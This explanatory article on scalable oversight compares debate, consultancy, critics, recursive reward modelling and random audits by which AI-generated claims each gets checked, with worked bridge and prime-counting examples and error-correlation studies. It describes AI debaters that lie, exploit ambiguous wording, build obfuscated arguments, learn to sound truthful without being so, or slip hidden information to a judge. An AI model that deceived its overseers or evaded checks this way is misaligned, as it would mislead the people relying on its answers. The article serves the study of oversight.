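# Which AI-generated claims get checked in debate, recursive oversight and audits

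## Why most claims in an AI system's answer go unchecked

Scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research, studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes most of its methods as aiming to help a judge find errors in the answers of a model that may be deceptive. Those answers are often long. A research report or a large piece of software may rest on hundreds or thousands of separate statements, and the person who has to accept or reject it can examine only a handful. The rules or habits of each oversight method therefore determine which statements get checked.

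A claim is a single statement in an AI system's output that can be true or false. Each step in an argument also counts as a claim. For example, "the beam is sound, so the floor is safe" contains the claim that the beam is sound and the claim that the floor is therefore safe. The judge is the person, or the weaker model standing in for a person, that must decide with limited time and knowledge whether to accept the answer. A procedure's selection rule determines which claims get examined. An opponent or the judge may choose them, or they may be drawn at random.

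### Time, knowledge and the cost of a check

The number of claims in an answer depends partly on how finely one divides it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used the sentence as their unit in studying deep research reports, the long surveys that AI systems compile by searching the web. A single report could contain hundreds of checkable claims, and checking a difficult one could take a specialist hours because the evidence was scattered across several technical papers. The team therefore selected only 40 claims from each report, favoring important and risky ones, and the annotation still took more than 400 hours of expert time.

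Checking claims is difficult as well as slow. The experts in that study were doctoral students working on questions from their own specialities, and without help they judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims correctly. In the pilot round, annotators lost focus over long sessions, and they worked more slowly and made worse judgements when questions came from even a closely related field. Some results can't be assessed by an unaided person at all. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give the examples of machine code, which is too technical for most people to assess, and the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem, which has delayed effects.

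Experimenters often deliberately limit what judges can check. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about stories they had not read. They saw only the quotations that the arguing experts chose to show them, at most about 1.8% of an average story per round, and lost points for every extra round they asked for.

Automated checkers can verify some claims cheaply, but they still skip others. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluator that grades a research report, breaks it into small claims and compares these with the sources the report cites, for about $0.50 to $1 per report. The paper notes that existing citation checkers typically look only at sentences with a citation marker, so uncited claims can go unchecked without anyone having decided they were safe to skip. DEER's evaluator traces an uncited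 claim back to a source cited earlier in the text. In the paper's worked example, it gives a sentence about why solar cells have become more efficient the reference from the sentence before it. But it finds no source for the claim that the new panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, so that claim isn't checked against outside evidence, although a reader might well want it checked first. In the configuration used, the extraction step also missed roughly 9% of the claims that human annotators had listed.

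*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) reviews benchmarks of scientific fact-checking and concludes that judging the validity of prose takes substantial resources, whether people or AI systems do it. On one benchmark of significant errors in published manuscripts, the models missed many of the errors and raised many false alarms. Better search is only a limited help because, as *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) points out, retrieval tools can find dozens of plausible sources, but a reader can cross-check only a few.

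Stronger models will probably improve on such scores, but they can also produce more text to check, and coverage depends on the balance between the two. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives a formula for it. Let R be the number of claims that arrive in a given period, C the cost of decisive evidence about one claim, and B the amount of checking that reviewers can do in that period. The "verification pressure" is then

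Λ = R × C / B,

and the share of claims that reviewers verify is 1/Λ whenever Λ exceeds 1. If 1,000 claims arrive in a week, each needs half an hour and the reviewers have 50 hours between them, Λ is 10 and nine claims in ten go unverified. Halving the cost of a check gains nothing if the number of claims doubles. The formula also assumes that chance decides which claims the reviewers get to, and this is the part that oversight methods try to improve on.

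### Debate, consultancy, critics, recursive oversight and audits

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, and training rewards each for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. A debater challenges a particular claim by asserting that it is false, which directs the judge's scrutiny to that claim.

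In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge can probe it only by asking questions. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a model can learn to sound truthful without being so.

A critic is a model that lists faults in another model's output for a judge to consider. In experiments that Recchia and colleagues call pioneering, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people identified about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read model-written critiques. The critic's list determines which claims get checked to the extent that the judge follows it.

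Recursive oversight uses AI systems to help the judge assess other AI systems. In recursive reward modelling, the version Leike and colleagues set out, a person trains a helper on a simple task by rating its work, then rates a more capable system with the helper's assistance, and repeats the process with increasingly capable systems. For a system that writes novels, helpers might summarise the plot and check the spelling. The person does a smaller share of the evaluation at each level.

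In a debate, recursion means arguing over one sub-claim of a contested claim, then over one of that sub-claim's own sub-claims, and so on until the judge can decide. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this narrowing with "factored cognition", a 2018 proposal from the research organisation Ought in which a person breaks a difficult task into pieces small enough to solve in a manageable time.

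An audit checks selected claims against evidence that does not depend on the system that made them, such as a laboratory record or a new measurement. The idea comes from the sampling inspection of manufactured goods. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applies it to AI-written texts. A reviewer draws a few claims at random and passes the text if none turns out to be false or unsupported.

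### One answer with 1,000 claims

Suppose a city asks an AI system whether an old road bridge can carry heavier buses, and the system answers yes. The answer rests on ten claims, including that the deck is strong enough, the piers are sound and the bearings still move. Each of these rests on ten more, making 100 at the second level. The claim that the piers are sound, for example, rests on one claim about each of the bridge's ten piers. Each second-level claim rests on another ten, making 1,000 at the bottom. One of the ten for pier 4 is that core sample 7 reached a certain strength in the laboratory. For simplicity, assume a claim holds only if all ten claims beneath it hold. At half an hour per claim, a judge would need 500 hours to check the bottom level alone.

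In a debate, a second AI system opposes the answer. It disputes the soundness of the piers, then that of pier 4, then the figure for core sample 7, at which point the judge fetches the laboratory's sheet and compares the numbers. The judge has seen 30 claims, ten at each level, and checked one. Irving and colleagues argued that a single path can be evidence about the entire tree of possible arguments, provided that both sides are strong, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which moves were best. The result depends almost entirely on the opponent. If it can identify a false claim anywhere among the thousand at the bottom level, it can lead the judge there in three steps. If only one of those claims were false, a judge who checked one at random would have a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

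Four things can happen to a claim that bears on the answer:

1. The judge checks it directly, as with core sample 7.
2. The two sides contest it and argument settles it. The judge never inspects pier 4, and draws a conclusion about it from the fate of the core sample.
3. The opponent could have contested it and did not, which makes it an unchallenged claim. The other 999 claims at the bottom end up here, together with 99 at the second level and 9 at the first.
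4. Nobody ever stated it. Perhaps the river has washed away gravel around the foundations since the last survey, and the answer does not mention the riverbed. All 1,110 supporting claims could then be true and the bridge still unsafe.

If the figure for the core sample is false, then by the rule of the example pier 4 fails, and so does the whole answer. But a correct figure doesn't logically imply anything about the other nine claims concerning that pier. The judge accepts them only because the opponent could have attacked any of them and chose this one instead.

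The third outcome also covers claims that are never written down. A debater may write out the support for a claim only once somebody disputes it, which leaves 1,080 of the 1,110 claims unwritten. These still count as unchallenged, because the opponent could have made the debater write out any of them by disputing the claim above it. The riverbed is different because it doesn't support any claim in the tree.

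A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the judge was shown the right claim. The answer might be wrong because of a seized bearing, while the opponent wins by misrepresenting a good core sample. Recchia and colleagues observe that research on oversight has mostly measured whether judges accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, and far less often whether they identify the real fault when they reject one.

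### Scrutiny during training and scrutiny before use

The bridge debate concerned an answer that the city was about to act on, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Debates supply the reward during training. Afterwards, the system can answer without a debate, although it could still simulate one to strengthen its answer. People would not judge most of the training debates either. Because human time is expensive, another model would learn to predict their verdicts and judge in their place. The city could therefore receive a yes without anyone having checked any of the 1,110 claims. Its grounds for trusting the answer would be indirect, because they would rest on the system having probably learned to avoid false claims after losing debates over them.

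That trust may not extend to a new question. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, presents debate as a source of training signal and disclaims any guarantee of robustness, including when conditions differ from those in training, as they may for an unusual bridge.

Gaps in coverage also do different damage in the two settings. Before use, an unexamined false claim misleads whoever relies on that one answer. In training, if no judge or helper ever examines a certain kind of claim, the system isn't penalised for errors of that kind and may keep making them in every later answer. Leike and colleagues recognised a similar danger in their own scheme. If the person who divides up the evaluation forgets one aspect of the task, the next system may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggested assigning another helper to criticise the division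 and name what it leaves out. They left open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from level to level.

For scrutiny before use, Bańka and Chudziak calculate what a passed audit is worth. If p is the probability, before the audit, that the answer is sound, and q the probability that an unsound answer passes, then a pass raises the probability of soundness to

p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

This example assumes that the bridge answer has a 50% chance of being sound before any checks, and that an unsound answer would contain exactly one false claim among the 1,000 at the bottom. If the answer is unsound, an auditor who checks 40 of these claims at random, the number that Huang and colleagues took from each report, misses the false one 96% of the time. A clean result therefore raises the probability that the answer is sound from 50% to only about 51%. In the same model, accepting the answer makes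 sense only if that probability is at least L / (V + L), where V is the value of accepting a sound answer and L is the loss from accepting an unsound one. If the loss from a failed bridge would be nine times the value of the new buses to the city, the threshold is 90%, and the auditor would have to check 889 of the 1,000 claims to reach it. Even that number assumes that the auditor never misjudges a claim, and the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study fell well short of that standard.

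## How debate lets an opponent choose the claim to be checked

Researchers have revised the rules of debate several times since 2018. In every version, an opponent has some influence over what the judge examines, but the versions differ in how much the judge has to read and in what happens to an answer when nobody objects.

### Statements in turn: the 2018 protocol

Under the original rules, two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to reward whichever debater made the most useful true statement. A debater chooses which claim to dispute by replying to one statement and ignoring the rest, since no rule determines the choice.

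The running example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. By then, the debaters have discussed the passport but not other considerations, such as Bali's beaches. Alice would lose if she responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

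A debater can defeat an opponent who has made several arguments by finding a flaw in one of them. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, a team loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues need the one-flaw rule to keep debates short, but they acknowledge that it fits awkwardly when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence. They propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated their confidence in it.

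To find out how much a single path can establish about the whole tree of arguments, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that must finish in polynomial time. This means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system can give it a solution to check, it can also answer those in the class NP. If a second system can then attack the solution, the program can determine whether any solution survives every objection, and each further exchange adds another layer of proposal and objection. With polynomially many exchanges and perfect play, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

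Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes there are below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers. She must also state the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, chooses a half to dispute. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 halvings, only one number is left in dispute, and the judge, who has so far only added and subtracted, tests whether it is prime. Bob can't win if all of Alice's counts are correct. If her total is wrong, he wins as long as he can always recognise a wrong half, which the proof ensures by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

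Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that debate would work badly, or very inefficiently, when an AI system relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout the training data. To confirm that the rule had worked, the judge would have to go through the data.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels. Two programs, the debaters, saw the whole digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and neither could misreport a pixel. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters announced their digits in advance and then chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With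 four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

Much of that gain came from the announcement, which committed the liar to one digit, so the judge had to compare only two digits instead of ten. When the judge chose among all ten, the honest side won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Pixels chosen in a contest were therefore more informative than random ones, but the advantage was smaller than in the headline figures.

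In a version of debate played by people, two debaters describe a photograph of a cat or a dog to a judge who cannot see it, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice claims that a pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win by revealing it. Irving and colleagues therefore treat Bob's choice not to reveal a pixel as an admission that Alice is telling the truth. They found it extremely difficult to lie in the game, though they played it only informally.

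### Objections and recursion: the human debates of 2019

Physics questions proved harder. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019 with people in every role. Only the debaters understood the physics. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. A typical question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide.

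In the early debates, the two sides wrote freely, in alternating statements of up to 350 characters. These debates did not work reliably, even with able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. An honest debater could identify the weak claim but couldn't make the opponent stay on it. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density varied within an iceberg. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters could also set the terms of the discussion by dividing the problem misleadingly and then making claims that were individually true.

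The team responded with a stricter procedure:

1. Both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters.
2. Each debater then objects to particular claims in the other's argument, or to the way the claims fit together. These objections also have a limit of 250 characters.
3. The debater on the receiving end concedes or contests each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument.
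4. One contested objection, together with the claim it attacks, becomes the topic of a new round, and the debaters leave everything else behind.
5. When the debate reaches a preset depth, or no contested objection remains, the judge decides between the claim and the objection in the final round. The winner of that round wins the whole debate.

The judge may use earlier rounds to understand what the words mean, but should rule only on the last pair. If the debate stops early because nobody is contesting anything, then under the rules the judge should assume that no obvious and acceptable objection to the other claims remains, and that the conceded objections would probably have succeeded.

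The rules did not settle how to choose among several contested objections. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater pick which one to recurse on, since honest debaters who could win under that rule should also win under a more favorable one. An honest debater therefore had to be ready to win on any objection still in dispute, and could not count on the judge ever reaching the most damaging one.

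The team illustrated the procedure with a miniature version of the counting problem. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one objects that there are eight. The dishonest debater has to put the extra prime somewhere, and claims that five of the nine are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that there are four, and the second round is about this disagreement. To defend the count of five, the dishonest debater claims that there are three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two more "between 5 and 10". The honest debater objects that there is only one in that range, and this becomes the subject of the last round. The judge can settle it by looking at a handful of numbers, without counting the primes up to 20.

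The 90% figure was a target, not a result. When the team wrote up the work, it was still finding failures easily and had postponed trials with outside judges and debaters.

### Cross-examination and the meaning of a claim

The phrase "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous, so the dishonest debater can wait to see which point the opponent attacks and then choose the reading that defends it. If the range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, and the claim is true. But 5 is also in the range up to 5, so adding the two counts includes it twice and gives the wrong number of primes up to 10. If the range excludes 5, the counts can be added, but the claim is false.

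The physics debates had the same problem. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. Explaining this switch in meaning took more space than the honest debater had, and judges often failed to follow the explanation. The team couldn't make ambiguous claims lose, because honest debaters also make ambiguous claims when limited to 250 characters.

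Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination as a remedy. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent wrote the disputed text. The copy has no information about which claim was attacked later, so it cannot fit its answer to the attack. In the example with the primes, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means before objecting. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, and the honest debater then attacks the count for that range. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two counts don't add up to the total.

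A debater may ask copies of its opponent the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who need not read the rest. If the copies answer consistently, the opponent has committed to one meaning, and the honest debater can attack whatever is false under that meaning. If they contradict one another, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. A copy may still answer evasively, for instance by saying that the question is badly framed. The team hoped that a judge who saw such a reply would stop the evasive debater from relying on the claim afterwards.

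The team couldn't copy people, so it used an approximation. When a debater's answer seemed to have changed to suit the later argument, the two sides went back to the earlier round and replayed the debate with the answer fixed. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could otherwise keep sending the debate back to earlier rounds.

If debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A debater couldn't show the judge such a solution in full, but separate copies of the debater can answer questions about small parts of it, and their answers must agree.

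### Stopping the debate at one step: doubly-efficient debate

If a proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, the honest debater may be able to win only by trying every possible solution. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater can beat a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power while using little more computation than solving the problem takes. If a solution takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T × log T. The protocols are called doubly efficient because the judge's work is small as well.

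The simplest version assumes that a human judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Debater A writes out every step of the solution. Debater B names one step it says is wrong and the earlier steps it depends on. The judge reads only these steps and checks the one B says is wrong. A wins if that step is correct, and otherwise B wins. The number of human judgements is the same whether the solution has a hundred steps or a million.

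Real people disagree, so the full version treats a human judgement as a random draw, as though someone picked a person from a crowd and asked for a yes or a no. Each step t then goes as follows:

1. A states a probability p̂(t) that the answer at this step is yes, given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. The debaters jointly generate a random number between 0 and 1, in a way that prevents either from controlling it. The answer at this step is yes if the number is no greater than p̂(t), and no otherwise.
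3. B may stop the debate, and should do so if A has broken the rules, for example by misstating the probability.

If B stops at step t, the judge gathers

r = 192 × d² × log 100

human judgements on that step alone, where d is 150 × K rounded up to a whole number. A loses if the share of yes answers differs from p̂(t) by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise. If B never stops the debate, the answer at the last step stands and the judge gathers no human judgements at all.

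K measures how sensitive the final result is to small shifts in people's judgements. If no individual probability shifts by more than some small amount, the probability of a final yes shifts by less than K times that amount. An average of many people's answers is robust to such shifts, but a result that depends on whether an odd or even number of people said yes is extremely fragile, because one changed answer reverses it.

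Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Debater A leaves one study out and estimates that three-quarters of people would call it flawed. If debater B disputes that estimate, it stops the debate and human raters answer that one question. A wins if the share of raters who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The raters never see the other studies, the statistical analysis or the conclusion.

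The proof shows that the number of judgements depends on K and not on the length of the task, but its constants are very large. With K equal to 1, d is 150 and r is about 20 million judgements (taking the natural logarithm), all on a single step. If K doubles, the number quadruples. For a task with fewer than 20 million steps, having a person carry out each step once would take fewer judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof that a computer can check, which has different constants, and they advise readers to trust those. They haven't given a number of judgements that would be usable in practice, and if K grows as fast as the square root of T, the number of judgements grows as fast as T.

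The protocol guarantees that the honest side wins with at least 60% probability, and taking a majority vote over repeated debates can raise this probability. It also relies on cross-examination, which for a language model can be as simple as questioning the same model again with the earlier debate messages removed from its input.

After training, the two models still run the protocol on each new task, but no people take part. Users accept A's output unless B stops the debate or points out a flaw, so B alone determines whether anything is examined further.

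B also has no reason to stop the debate over a very small misstatement by A, because the judge would rule against B. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use this tolerance to pass the judge information unrelated to the question, with little effect on its chance of winning.

### How little of a debate a judge must read

The protocols above limit the number of human judgements, but a judge also has to find the disputed step in a transcript that may be very long. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure this work by "debate query complexity", the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the question and the debate to be sure of reaching the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

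Their main construction uses a computation built from simple gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, then looks up the gate's output and its two inputs and checks whether they match. If they do, Alice wins, unless Bob has pointed to the final gate and its output contradicts the answer she is defending. For a computation with s gates the judge therefore reads at most

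log₂ s + 3

bits. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit to the judge's reading. For a computation with a trillion gates, 43 bits are enough, and 40 of them only tell the judge where to look.

The judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question. Choosing at random which bits to read lowers this minimum by at most about three. For a million-bit question the minimum is 20, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give "around 20 queries" as the number needed in practice, however hard the problem. Their upper bound is higher for long computations, as the trillion-gate example shows, but still tiny compared with the transcript. They also prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide essentially everything that debate can decide. This class of problems is called PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra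 information supplied in advance for each length of question.

For the bridge in the earlier example, this means 11 binary digits are enough to identify any one of the 1,110 supporting claims. The judge would still have to understand the claim, which may take much more effort than comparing three bits. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows how the computation fits together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still check so little with limited debaters or if the judge were itself a large language model, and whether debates between real language models show this.

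### Drawing the next sub-claim at random

A judge can read so little only if Bob knows which gate is wrong. He may not know, and Alice can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that lets Bob choose the claim to be checked without knowing where the error is. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or draws a sub-claim at random for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges only the last sub-claim drawn.

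Suppose Alice says a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on the subject, 66 of them, are sound and support it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers are sound and support it, so at least 17 of her 66 sub-claims are false. Checking one at random then has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If she had said that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false sub-claim could overturn the majority, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Under the new rule, Bob would win by pointing out this weakness. The rule deals with arguments that troubled Irving and colleagues, in which many pieces of evidence count and none is decisive.

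Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. If Alice's claim is false, Bob can arrange the draw to have at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false sub-claim. In the example with 66 papers, ρ is about 4. Over d rounds, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d, so with three rounds and a ρ of 4 it is at least 1 in 64. About 190 repetitions would raise the chance of ending on a false claim at least once to 95%, whereas the full tree, with 99 sub-claims under each claim, would have 970,299 claims at the bottom. The repetitions don't put an honest Alice at risk, because every sub-claim she calls true is true.

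The bridge is a much worse case. Every claim there needs all ten claims beneath it, so ρ is 10 at each level and ρ³ is 1,000, the number of claims at the bottom of the tree. Random draws therefore save nothing over checking everything. A cleverer way of drawing would not help much, because Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can only put questions to human judgement, without knowing anything about its structure, needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find a flawed sub-claim.

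## What may be inferred when nobody challenges a claim

At the end of the bridge debate, the judge has checked one claim and the opponent has left more than a thousand others alone. The argument for accepting those others has four premises. If one of them were false, the opponent would

- (a) know that it was false,
- (b) be able to point to the fault,
- (c) gain by doing so, and
- (d) convince the judge.

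An opponent's silence suggests that a claim is probably true only if the opponent would probably have challenged a false one. An opponent may know that a long argument is wrong and still be unable to find the faulty step, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. It may also believe the false claim, have better uses for its turn, or face a judge who won't listen.

### The assumption that one debater is honest

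In their 2019 rules, Barnes and colleagues instructed the judge to assume that "at least one debater is perfectly honest and never lies or misleads". A debater therefore loses if the judge finds compelling evidence that they lied or misled. When both debaters agree about a claim, the judge can treat it as true. The team thought looking for evidence of a lie could be much easier than weighing one whole argument against another.

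A judge can't infer that an unchallenged claim is true just because one debater is honest. An honest debater who shares the opponent's false belief will agree to it, so the judge also has to assume that the honest debater knows the facts. A debater who says nothing about a claim also hasn't agreed to it. Cross-examination can help here, because a debater can ask an earlier copy of the opponent whether it accepts the claim. Barnes and colleagues listed this as an advantage of cross-examination, since the two sides can establish a pool of claims they both accept before the main debate starts.

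Both debaters may also be lying. Suppose each says that an engineer inspected the bridge last year, when nobody did. A judge who follows the instruction will believe them. Barnes and colleagues accepted this because they think the judge's verdicts only have to make honesty the best strategy. They require the judge to prefer an honest debater to a dishonest one more than half the time, whatever strategy the dishonest one uses. If the judge does, two liars are never in a stable position, because at least one of them wins half the time or less and would do better by being honest. The judge's mistakes when both debaters lie therefore don't change the best strategy.

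Training starts far from optimal play, however, and the team had not fully worked out how the assumption would affect that stage. Two untrained models may both make many false claims. If judges favor a completely honest debater over a dishonest one but don't reliably favor a debater who tells five lies over one who tells ten, a model gains nothing by lying less and may never learn to be honest. A reader who commented on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues suggested that models might still have a reason to lie less if many debates end when one side catches the other in a lie, because the more frequent liar will usually be caught first. If 10% of one debater's statements are catchable lies and 5% of the other's, the debater who lies more will be caught first about two times in three. The reader added that much depends on how far judges reward corrections on irrelevant points. It also depends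 on somebody noticing the lies, and an untrained opponent may stay silent because it hasn't learned to look for them.

### How much silence should change the judge's mind

Let f be the probability, before the debate, that a claim is false. Let d be the chance that the opponent challenges the claim if it is false, and t the chance that the opponent challenges it if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unchallenged claim is false is

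f × (1 − d) / (f × (1 − d) + (1 − f) × (1 − t)).

Suppose that one claim in ten is false, and that the opponent challenges 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 10 of the 100 false ones and 855 of the 900 true ones go unchallenged. So 10 of the 865 unchallenged claims are false, and the lack of a challenge lowers the probability that a claim is false from 10% to about 1.2%. That is a large drop, but challenging 90% of false claims is demanding. If the opponent must know about the fault, be able to locate it and have a reason to mention it, each of these conditions has to hold about 96.5% of the time, given the ones before it, to reach 90%.

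An opponent that objects to nearly everything also weakens the inference. If it challenged half of the true claims as well, only 450 of them would go unchallenged, and the 10 false claims it missed would make up 2.2% of all unchallenged claims. If it challenged true and false claims equally often, the judge could infer nothing from its silence.

The formula also works for a whole answer if d is the chance that the opponent contests an unsound answer and t is the chance that it contests a sound one. In the earlier audit of the bridge answer, which had a 50% chance of being sound, checking 40 random claims and finding no errors raised that chance to about 51%. If d is 90% and t is 5%, the opponent's silence raises it to 90.5%, just above the city's threshold of 90%. Silence raises the chance much more than the audit did because the example assumes the opponent can survey all the claims, while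 the auditor saw only 40.

### Errors that both debaters share

Barnes and colleagues relied on the two debaters being copies of one model, so that each knows everything the other knows. This helps catch deliberate lies, because if a debater knows that the figure for core sample 7 is false, so does its copy. But a copy also starts with all the same honest mistakes, so it is the least likely opponent to catch them. Even deliberate lies may go unchallenged, because copies with limited computing time may each spend it on their own case and never examine the other's closely. Letting both debaters draw on the same internal computation might help with this, but it would make their mistakes even more alike.

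Studies of the errors that models have in common suggest that using an opponent from a different company is a weaker remedy than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions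 that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Some agreement between good models is inevitable. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. To allow for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

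where the expected figure is the agreement between two unrelated models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means complete agreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its own band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Goel and colleagues could not establish why.

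The pattern of shared errors persists in more recent models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 of them on ten groups of benchmark questions. They scored each pair on how often both models gave the same wrong answer, where 0 is the rate expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also estimated how differently two models generate text by testing how much one model's answers to open-ended questions help a program compress the other's. The pairs that differed least averaged 0.167 for shared errors, and the pairs that differed most averaged 0.086. Careful pairing might therefore roughly halve the excess over chance. Choosing models whose answers differ in meaning would have made almost no difference, because the scores at the two ends of that scale were 0.141 and 0.139.

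For debate, these corrected scores are too favorable. Tieman and Markou's correction adjusts for wrong options that attract most models, so an error that nearly every model makes hardly raises any pair's score. The uncorrected figures are more relevant, because a judge who trusts unchallenged claims is misled just as much by an error all models share as by one only two models share. For four example pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Tieman and Markou report that both models gave the same wrong answer in between 2.1% and 46.5% of the cases in which at least one was wrong. If one model made a false claim, the chance that the other believed it too would be at least as high as the pair's percentage, because the denominator also includes cases in which only the other model was wrong.

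In the benchmark from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A model that alone has the right answer loses a vote, but it could win a debate if it were chosen to oppose and could show the judge why the others were wrong. Nobody knows in advance which model that will be, and some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

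All these measurements come from models working alone on questions with fixed answers. In a debate, an opponent reads someone else's argument and might notice a flaw in it that it would have missed alone, or might be persuaded of something false. Goel and colleagues left the study of debate for later work.

Shared errors are easy to add to the calculation. Let s be the share of false claims that the opponent also believes. It treats these as true, and so challenges only a fraction t of them. Its overall chance of challenging a false claim falls from d to

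(1 − s) × d + s × t.

With d at 90% and t at 5% as before, silence leaves the judge with these probabilities:

| Share of false claims or unsound answers that the opponent also believes (s) | Claim with a 10% chance of being false before the debate | Bridge answer with a 50% chance of being unsound before the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 16% |
| 30% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 46.5% | 5.5% | 34% |
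| 100% | 10% | 50% |

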